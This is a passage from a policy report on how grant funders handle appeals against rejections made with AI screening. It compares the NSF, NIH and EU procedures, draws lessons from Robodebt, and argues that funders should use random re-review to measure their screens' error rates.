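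NSF also excludes fellowships, travel grants, several types of small or urgent proposal, and preliminary proposals that it merely "discourages". In December 2025 it extended the exclusion to all remaining proposals under its small-business programmes.

NSF's reconsideration process doesn't properly address proposals returned under the newer rule on "insufficient content". These returns aren't on the list of exclusions, so applicants can apparently ask for reconsideration. But NSF says that for returned proposals the official will decide whether the project was "inappropriate for NSF consideration", which concerns its subject, not how much detail the proposal contained. NSF could fix this by adding one sentence to its guide.

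### Rejections without any appeal

The "la Caixa" Foundation allows no redress for proposals dismissed at the eligibility stage of its 2026 HealthCare call. That rule does not appear to cover AI rejections, because the foundation describes only a staff check of formal requirements at that stage. Its biomedical programme, which does use AI, does not allow appeals either, although the foundation discussed exploring a redress procedure in its 2024 paper on the system.

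HealthCare applicants who reach expert review get comments and a comparison with other proposals, but they can't appeal at that point either. The foundation uses an AI tool to warn reviewers about possible errors or inconsistencies in their reports before they submit them. This might prevent some of the factual mistakes that would be grounds for an appeal at NIH.

### An error that was not in the file

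The EU's 2025 Creative Europe call for cultural cooperation projects shows why applicants need a way to appeal decisions based on even a simple eligibility rule. Each organisation could take part in no more than three proposals. After the results came out on 12 November, some organisations discovered that other applicants had listed them as associated partners without their knowledge, which put them over the limit and made their proposals ineligible. According to Culture Action Europe's *Questions unanswered* (2025), the online system notified partners when someone added them to a proposal, but not associated partners. Culture Action Europe had evidence of more than 30 affected proposals and had heard there might be nearly 70.

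Nothing suggests that AI was involved. But if AI had applied the rule, human review or a comparison with similar cases would probably not have revealed the mistake, because the records showed more than three proposals and the rule allowed three. The records left out that nobody had asked the organisation's permission, and the organisation was more likely than anyone else to know this.

The European Education and Culture Executive Agency (EACEA), which ran the call, at first stressed that applicants were responsible for respecting the limit, and invited those affected to file redress requests. In a December letter, EACEA (2025) said it was investigating the complaints and would re-evaluate the related proposals if requests succeeded. In a later summary, *Creative Europe Cooperation Call 2025*, IETM wrote that the agency was still reassessing requests, and no final outcome appears to be public.

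### Who can file and who decides

In the Creative Europe case, only a project's coordinator could file a redress request, so a partner organisation had to persuade its coordinator to act. Culture Action Europe pointed out that the coordinator entitled to complain about an unauthorised listing could be the one who had made it.

US researchers also depend on their institutions. NIH accepts an appeal only if the official who signs applications for the researcher's institution agrees to it. At NSF, a researcher can start the first stage alone, but the organisation's chief executive must sign a request for the second. Getting this approval is easy at a small charity but may be harder for a junior researcher at a large university.

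The main features of the procedures are as follows:

| Procedure | Who decides | Time to file | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | Advisory council, unless staff agree to a re-review first | Up to 30 days after the council meets | Re-review of the same application |
| NSF | Assistant director, then deputy director | 90 days, then 60 days for the second stage | New decision, with no guarantee of an award |
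| Horizon Europe | Committee of staff who did not take part in the evaluation | 30 days | Re-evaluation |
| Creative Europe 2025 | Separate unit of EACEA | About a month | Re-evaluation |

NSF's assistant director can pass a case to another official, but only one who had no part in the original review. For an AI rejection, the same principle should exclude whoever chose the software or set the cut-off. Running the application through the same model again wouldn't be an independent review.

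*Grants Scientific Review Appeals*, the procedure of NIH's allergy and infectious diseases institute (NIAID), warns applicants that advisory council members rarely disagree with the first review. An appeal fails if the council takes no action. If the council supports the appeal, NIAID sends its recommendation to NIH's Center for Scientific Review, which makes the final decision on a re-review.

Even when a factual error is obvious, NIH's council can deny an appeal because it thinks the error made no difference. An applicant usually can't prove otherwise, since human reviewers can't forget what they read. With a language model, the funder's staff can correct the error, run the application again several times and see whether it moves above the cut-off. To do this, they need to have kept the same version of the model and its instructions, and the applicant needs a right to ask for the test.

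### Winning too late

An applicant who wins an appeal at NIH gets a second review of the same, unchanged application. This usually happens in the next round, so even a successful appeal delays the project by several months. At NIAID, the new reviewers don't see the earlier critiques or the appeal letter. This protects their independence, but nobody warns them about the original mistake. The new score is final, even if it is worse than the first.

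NIH won't review a revised version of an application while an appeal is pending. NIAID therefore suggests that applicants consider whether to revise and resubmit instead. That advice is sensible after a real review, because the critiques show what to improve. But an applicant wrongly rejected by AI might have to rewrite a sound proposal just to pass the screening.

NSF has 45 days to answer a first request and 30 days to answer a second, but can take longer if it explains why. An applicant who used all the time allowed could get a final answer 225 days after the rejection. By then the funder may have committed the year's budget. In a December 2025 memo, NSF told staff to commit as much of its 2026 money as possible by 30 September. A reply on 4 October to a request filed on 20 August would meet the 45-day limit but come four days after the 30 September date. NSF might be able to pay from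 the following year's budget, where the proposal would compete with new ones. NSF warns in its rules that an applicant may not get an award even if she proves an error.

Culture Action Europe argued that the EU should fund any successful re-evaluated proposals on top of the existing winners. At the call's success rate of 5–6%, 70 re-evaluated proposals would probably produce about four winners.

A funder that uses an AI screen can estimate how much money to hold back for appeals. In the earlier example of 1,000 applications, a screen about as accurate as Gemma would place about 22 of the reviewers' top 200 in the lowest fifth. If the funder planned to make 200 awards and nobody checked the AI's rejections, it would need to reserve 11% of its budget to fund all 22 on appeal. If two people first read every flagged application and missed 17% of the false rejections, as in the earlier calculation,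 about four would remain, and a 2% reserve would cover them. Both figures assume that every wrongly rejected applicant appeals, so the real need would probably be lower.

### How often appeals succeed

Funders publish few figures on appeals, and apparently none on appeals against AI-assisted rejections. Some of the clearest numbers are from NSF in the 1990s, long before language models. In the 1996 fiscal year, NSF received 53 formal requests for reconsideration and reversed one decision, according to its *National Science Foundation Merit Review FY 1996*. In 1998 it again received 53 requests and reversed three decisions. Three applicants appealed further, to the deputy director, and all lost, according to NSF's *Merit Review Report*.

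Over the two years, about 4% of requests succeeded. NSF received more than 244,000 reviews in 1998, an average of 8.6 per proposal, which implies about 28,000 proposals. Fewer than one in 500 of these proposals led to a formal request.

The low success rate could mean that NSF made few serious mistakes, or that its senior officials were reluctant to overrule their colleagues. Counts of formal appeals can also leave out some corrections. At NIAID, if the program officer and the official who ran the review agree that an application deserves a re-review, the case never reaches the council. An auditor should count these cases too.

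These rates are a poor guide to what would happen with AI screening. Applicants in 1998 had an average of 8.6 reviews, whereas applicants rejected only by software have none. More of them would probably appeal, and more would probably deserve to win.

### Grants terminated for changed priorities

Organisations that already have a grant may have stronger rights than applicants, but two recent rulings show that this depends on the reason the agency gives for its decision. The Departmental Appeals Board at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH, can review a refusal to pay a cost, a termination or refusal to continue funding because the grantee broke the terms, and a decision that a grant was invalid from the start.

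NIH terminated two training grants at Clark Atlanta University in April 2025 because they no longer matched its priorities. In one termination letter, NIH told the university that it had to object to the agency before it could appeal to the board. The university did so for both grants, lost, and then appealed. NIH then told the board that the letter had contained "standard language" and that the board had no jurisdiction. Under its rules, the board had to accept NIH's opinion unless that opinion was clearly wrong. The board rejected the appeal on 30 December 2025, almost nine months after the terminations, according to the ruling published by HHS.

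A month later the board rejected an appeal by Southern Illinois University Edwardsville for the same reason. According to HHS, NIH had upheld that termination on the grounds that the project "supports DEI and does not align with the agency's priorities". The board did not decide in either case whether NIH had acted lawfully.

Neither ruling mentions AI, but both affect how a grantee could challenge an AI flag. If an HHS agency refused to cover a payment that AI had flagged as suspicious, the grantee could appeal to the board. If the AI misread the project's description and the agency ended the whole grant as a poor fit with its priorities, the board could not review the mistake. The grantee would have to ask the agency to reconsider or go to court, and so would have weaker appeal rights against the more serious decision.

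NSF is rewriting its rules and accepted comments on its draft until 24 August 2026. FASEB, which represents US societies in experimental biology, reports in its *Washington Update* that it asked NSF to limit terminations and preserve "a meaningful right of appeal".

### The case for narrow appeals

Funders have good reason to keep appeals about merit narrow, because allowing everyone to appeal on merit would mostly reward persistence. Reviewers disagree so much that many rejected applicants would do better with a different group. Suppose three reviewers score each of 1,000 applications, and the funder supports the 200 with the highest averages, then gives each of the other 800 three new reviewers. At the UK rate of agreement, and if scores follow bell curves, about 114 of the 800 would score in the top fifth the second time, even if nobody had made a mistake.

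Appeals also take reviewers' time and leave other applicants uncertain about their results. NIH reserves the right to suspend appeals temporarily in specific circumstances.

The arguments against appeals on merit are much weaker when no expert has read the application, because the applicant is asking for a first expert opinion. Disagreement among experts is a reason not to replace one expert's judgement with another's, but it doesn't justify upholding a rejection by an AI screen that predicts experts' scores poorly. An applicant who appeals should only have to show that the funder rejected her proposal on merit without anyone reading it, not that the proposal would have won.

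This would not cancel out the time saved by AI, even if every rejected applicant appealed. A funder that rejects 200 of 1,000 applications without review avoids 600 reviews, at three per application, or 2,400 hours at four hours each. Two people could each spend half an hour on all 200 appealed applications, for a total of 200 hours. If they sent 38% to full review, as the "la Caixa" reviewers did in 2025, those reviews would take another 912 hours. The funder would still keep just over half of its saving. But if anywhere near that many applicants did appeal, it would be simpler to have people read the applications before rejecting them.

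## Using appeals and random re-review to find and correct errors

An upheld appeal corrects one decision. If the mistake came from an AI screen, it probably affected other applicants too, because the screen applied the same instructions to everyone. A funder that reinstates only the applicant who appealed leaves the others rejected and will probably repeat the mistake in the next round.

### From one appeal to a corrected screen

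Suppose an applicant appeals because the screen reported that her proposal had no safety plan, when the plan was in an annex. Staff find the plan and reinstate the proposal. They should then do five more things:

1. Record the cause ("the software does not read annexes"), not just the result ("appeal upheld").
2. Search the other rejections for the same fault, in this case by listing every rejected proposal with an annex.
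3. Reopen those cases without waiting for the applicants to ask.
4. Change the rule, prompt or model that caused the fault.
5. Retest the screen before the next round.

The search can help staff use a single appeal to find the same error in other proposals. If they find that the software skipped annexes in 20 other rejected proposals, they know which 20 to read, though some may have deserved rejection anyway.

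The retest should include a backtest of the new version, so staff can check which flags change. The applicant's own proposal passing isn't enough, because the correction was written with that proposal in mind. A prompt that makes the model lenient about safety plans might pass her proposal along with several that have no plan.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when an agency treats every appeal as a separate case. The scheme ran from 2015 to 2020 and used automated rules, not AI, to reclaim welfare payments. It raised more than 400,000 debts, according to Field's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*.

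The software took a person's income from tax records and spread it evenly over the fortnights covered by the record. But entitlement to benefits depended on what the person earned in each fortnight. A student might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then claim benefits for the other half and correctly report no income. If the record covered the whole year, averaging would give her A$500 in every fortnight, so she would seem to have hidden A$500 a fortnight while on benefits. She would have to prove otherwise or repay the supposed debt.

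This use of averaging was unlawful except as a last resort in very rare circumstances. The department's lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the legislation. Both facts come from *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024), a judge's account that draws on the findings of the official inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023).

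Some people appealed to a tribunal, which questioned the legal basis for averaging in 431 decisions between 2016 and 2022 and accepted the method in about 114. In March 2017 one tribunal member, Professor Carney, set aside a debt and held that the method itself was unlawful. The department found no grounds to challenge his ruling, but it kept averaging other people's incomes and did not mention the ruling in later cases. It reasoned that some tribunal members still accepted the method.

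The department could have settled the disagreement by taking a case to the tribunal's second tier, which, unlike the first, usually published its decisions. According to Kyrou, someone recommended against a challenge in May 2018 because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole scheme.

The rulings also did not reach people who should have known about them. The commission found that nobody had told the head of the department about the adverse decisions. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the official who ran internal reviews admitted to the inquiry that she had never read a key 2017 ruling.

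The commission concluded that the two departments had no system for reviewing tribunal decisions or raising important ones with senior officers. A better record would have helped but might not have been enough, because whoever wrote the 2018 recommendation understood what the tribunal's decisions meant for the scheme and wanted to keep them out of public view. A funder should therefore send its record of upheld appeals to someone with no stake in keeping the AI screen, and publish at least a summary.

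Australia has since replaced the tribunal with one that must publish decisions with significant legal or policy implications, and whose president must tell ministers about systemic problems. Kyrou is confident that these and other changes would prevent another Robodebt. But in October 2024 the Department of Social Services announced that it would review another group of benefit debts using its own interpretation of the law, even though a tribunal ruling that August had cast doubt on its method. Publishing decisions makes it easier to notice when a department does this, but doesn't prevent it.

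Applicants for grants have less protection than the people who challenged Robodebt, because most funders' own staff or advisers decide their appeals.

### What agencies do with upheld appeals

The October 2024 announcement appears in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024), which examined how four Australian agencies use tribunal decisions. The Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about government, was one of the checks that the commission criticised for failing to hinder Robodebt, according to the preface quoted in APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024).

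Of the four agencies, Comcare, which handles workers' compensation, had the most complete procedure. After each tribunal decision, staff meet to discuss what it means for other cases. They enter the lessons in a register that goes to the policy and litigation teams, and a monthly report tracks how often the tribunal upholds Comcare's decisions.

None of the four agencies paid much attention to cases they settled before a hearing, even though about three-quarters of Comcare's tribunal cases end that way. Funders could easily overlook such cases too. A program officer who quietly reinstates an application before the appeal reaches a committee helps that applicant, but may leave no record of the error for others to learn from.

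The Commonwealth Ombudsman recommends setting measurable targets for improvement and reporting quarterly to senior executives, including on the share of decisions overturned. It also warns that staff may manipulate a measure once it becomes a target. For example, a funder could reduce its share of overturned decisions by upholding fewer appeals.

Comcare publishes its results against its own targets for tribunal work, but these results do not list corrections. No grant funder seems to publish such a list. The Croatian Science Foundation's appeals committee came fairly close in September 2026 when it described recurring faults in reviewers' scores, although describing the faults did not correct them. After each round, a funder could publish a short table showing the cause of each upheld appeal, the number of other cases reopened and the change made. Applicants could then check whether the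 same fault might have affected them.

### Why appeals miss most errors

Ho and colleagues think individual appeals probably do little to make a whole system more accurate. To appeal successfully, an applicant has to know about the error, be able to prove it and have the time to pursue it. Many wrongly rejected applicants will not meet all three conditions.

Suppose a funder rejects 800 applications after AI screening and 80 of the rejections are wrong. Wrongly rejected applicants are somewhat more likely to appeal:

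| | Wrongly rejected | Rightly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 80 | 720 |
| Share that appeal | 5% | 2% |
| Appeals | 4 | about 14 |
| No appeal | 76 | about 706 |

The funder receives about 18 appeals. At most four of them reveal an error, and 76 errors stay hidden. Real appeal rates may be even lower, as NSF's were in the 1990s.

The funder can't work out its error rate from these appeals. If it upholds all four good ones, it will have overturned 0.5% of all its rejections and 22% of those appealed, while the true error rate is 10%.

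Changes over time are also hard to interpret. If the funder halved its errors from 80 to 40, it would expect two good appeals instead of four. But with such small numbers, it would get at least as many good appeals as the year before about a quarter of the time. A drop from four to two could equally mean that applicants had given up on the procedure.

### Random re-review

A funder that wants to know its error rate has to look for errors itself. In a random re-review, staff use random numbers to pick some rejected applications and send them for full expert review. They should mix these with applications that passed the screen and not tell the reviewers which are which.

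A random re-review, unlike planted errors, tests the result of the whole process. If the funder re-reviews 100 of the 800 rejections and finds ten errors, the true error rate is probably about 5% to 18%, or about 40 to 140 wrong rejections in all. With 200 re-reviews and 20 errors, the range would narrow to about 6% to 15%.

| | Appeals | Random re-review |
|---|---|---|
| Rejections examined | 18 | 100 |
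| Errors found | 4 at most | about 10 |
| Errors left | at least 76 | about 70 |
| Estimated error rate | none | 5–18% |

Staff find more errors per file through appeals than through random re-review, and applicants who appeal often explain what went wrong. Like appeals, random re-review leaves most errors in place. It mainly helps the funder judge whether the screen is good enough to keep using.

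The funder should decide in advance what result would make it stop relying on the AI screening. If it can accept an error rate of 5%, for example, it could agree to review all 800 rejections if the sample contains ten or more errors. If the true rate were 5%, the sample would contain that many errors less than 3% of the time. CRANE promised to reassess every application only after public criticism, and it had not measured the error rate in this way. The re-review also has to finish before the panel meets, so that the funder can return wrongly rejected applications to the competition.

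At three reviews per application and four hours per review, re-reviewing 100 applications takes 1,200 hours. Fully reviewing all 800 would have taken 9,600 hours, so the check uses an eighth of the time the screen saved.

Random re-review can miss problems that affect small groups of applicants. If a tenth of the rejections went to small charities, a random sample of 100 rejections would include about ten of them, which is too few to estimate their error rate reliably. The funder can sample more small charities, as long as it gives each of them less weight when it calculates the overall error rate.

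### Comparing the screen with human decisions

Some of the ten apparent errors would be due to luck. In the earlier example of 800 rejections made by human reviewers alone, new reviewers would have put about 114 in the top fifth, so re-reviewing 100 of them would find about 14 apparent errors. A funder that found ten among the AI's rejections might wrongly conclude that the screen was worse than its reviewers.

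To avoid this, the funder can re-review some applications that human reviewers rejected in earlier rounds, and so make the comparison with human error that Ho and colleagues recommend.

The USDA Food and Nutrition Service regularly measures how often US states make mistakes when they deny, suspend or end food assistance. The national error rate was 44% in the 2024 fiscal year, and Georgia's was 82%, according to NCDHHS's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program*. These rates include late decisions and unclear letters, so they don't show how many people were wrongly refused food. A funder should report wrong outcomes and procedural faults separately.

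The same program also checks its reviewers' work. States review about 50,000 household files a year for errors in the amounts paid, and federal staff then review about half of those again, according to FOX 4's *USDA*. A funder could do this on a small scale by having someone from another funder repeat part of its re-review.

### The selective labels problem

Random re-review also gives a funder information it would otherwise never have. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) illustrates the problem with bail. A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases him. If an algorithm would have released someone the judge jailed, nobody can observe whether the algorithm was right. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) points out that lenders have the same problem, because they never learn whether a rejected borrower would have repaid.

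For grants, the problem arises at two stages, because only applications that pass the screen get expert scores and only those that win money produce results. If a funder tested its screen using only the current round's scored applications, it would find no false rejections, however many there were, because the applications the screen rejected have no scores.

Statistical methods can sometimes fill part of the gap. *The Selective Labels Problem* proposes one called contraction, which uses differences between decision-makers. Suppose flagged applications are randomly divided between two officers, one who reinstates 60% and another who reinstates 20%. Experts then score many applications that the lenient officer reinstated but the strict officer would have rejected. The funder can test a stricter screen on all the files the lenient officer reinstated, but it still learns nothing about the 40%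 that officer rejected.

De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that standard corrections for unrepresentative data often fail here. They suggest using cases on which experts consistently agree. A funder could treat applications that experts almost always reject as true rejections, even without a full review. That would be risky if the experts had seen the AI's flag first or had the same blind spots, because the model would learn their shared mistakes.

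It is also hard to compare an algorithm with people who had information it lacked, such as a program officer who had met the applicant. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only partial conclusions for such cases, and exact conclusions require stronger assumptions.

Funders can get the missing expert scores more easily than courts or banks can get missing outcomes. A bank has to risk its money to find out whether a rejected borrower would repay, while a funder only has to pay for more reviews. But to learn how rejected projects would have turned out, the funder would have to finance some of them.

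### Why retraining on appeals can favour large institutions

Each upheld appeal is a confirmed mistake, so the funder could retrain the model on these cases or add them as examples to a language model's instructions. If it uses no other cases, however, the corrections will mainly reflect the kind of applicant who appeals.

Suppose half of the 80 wrong rejections went to large universities with grant offices and half to small organisations. The universities appeal in 8% of these cases and the small organisations in 2%, so the overall rate is still 5%. Over five similar rounds, the funder would collect about 16 corrections from universities and four from small organisations, although both groups had the same number of wrong rejections.

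The retrained screen would probably get better at recognising good proposals written in the universities' style. It would still make errors on small organisations' proposals, and most of those organisations would still not appeal. The number of upheld appeals would fall, so the screen would seem to have improved for everyone.

No study of grants seems to have measured this effect, but the assumption behind it is reasonable. The Commonwealth Ombudsman notes that people may lack the resources or knowledge to ask for a review even from Australian tribunals, where many reviews are free.

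Random re-review gives the funder better data for retraining than appeals do because every rejected application has the same chance of selection. If the funder re-reviews 100 of 800 rejected applications, each of the 100 should count eight times when staff combine them with a group in which every application received full review. Staff can still use appeals to find specific faults, such as the unread annexes.

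### Evaluation as part of due process

When US courts decide how much protection people are due before losing a benefit, they weigh three things: the person's interest, the risk of a wrong decision and the value of further safeguards, and the government's interest, including cost. An agency that has never measured its error rate can't properly assess the risk of error or the value of further safeguards. Ho and colleagues therefore treat evaluation as part of due process, not just as good management.

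Lawsuits about individual cases often don't produce this kind of evidence. The federal case over Michigan's fraud detection software depended largely on the wording of notices, not on how the agency had designed and supervised the system. But in a Missouri case about food assistance, the judge ordered the agency to report its waiting times and the share of refusals that resulted from missed interviews. Grant applicants would have trouble getting such an order because their due process claims are weaker, but the practical argument for measuring errors applies equally to grants.

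Ho and colleagues want agencies to keep evaluating their AI after launch, because rules, users and data change. Some agencies resist this, including Wisconsin's unemployment agency, which rejected a call for ongoing testing of its AI, apparently because it thought this meant retraining the model. A funder can re-review a sample of applications every round without retraining its model.

The evaluation also has to cover whether and how staff use the software. In 1989 the US tax agency, the IRS, tested a system that guided its telephone staff through callers' questions. Early results suggested a 21% improvement in accuracy. Auditors then found that the IRS had not considered whether staff used the system properly, or at all. The White House budget office refused further money until the IRS had done more testing.

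Ho and colleagues acknowledge drawbacks to their proposal. If every use of AI needs exhaustive testing, agencies may keep a bad manual process because nobody requires them to test it. Lawmakers may also demand evaluation without funding it, which some say is one reason an earlier US law on evidence in government made slow progress. They propose matching the effort to the possible harm, allowing small pilots with a fallback, and reserving part of each AI contract's budget for evaluation.

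Even 100 re-reviews may be too many for a small funder, but it could re-review ten rejections a round and add up the results over several rounds. The results can only be combined while the screen stays the same, so the funder has to start counting again each time it corrects a fault found through an appeal.
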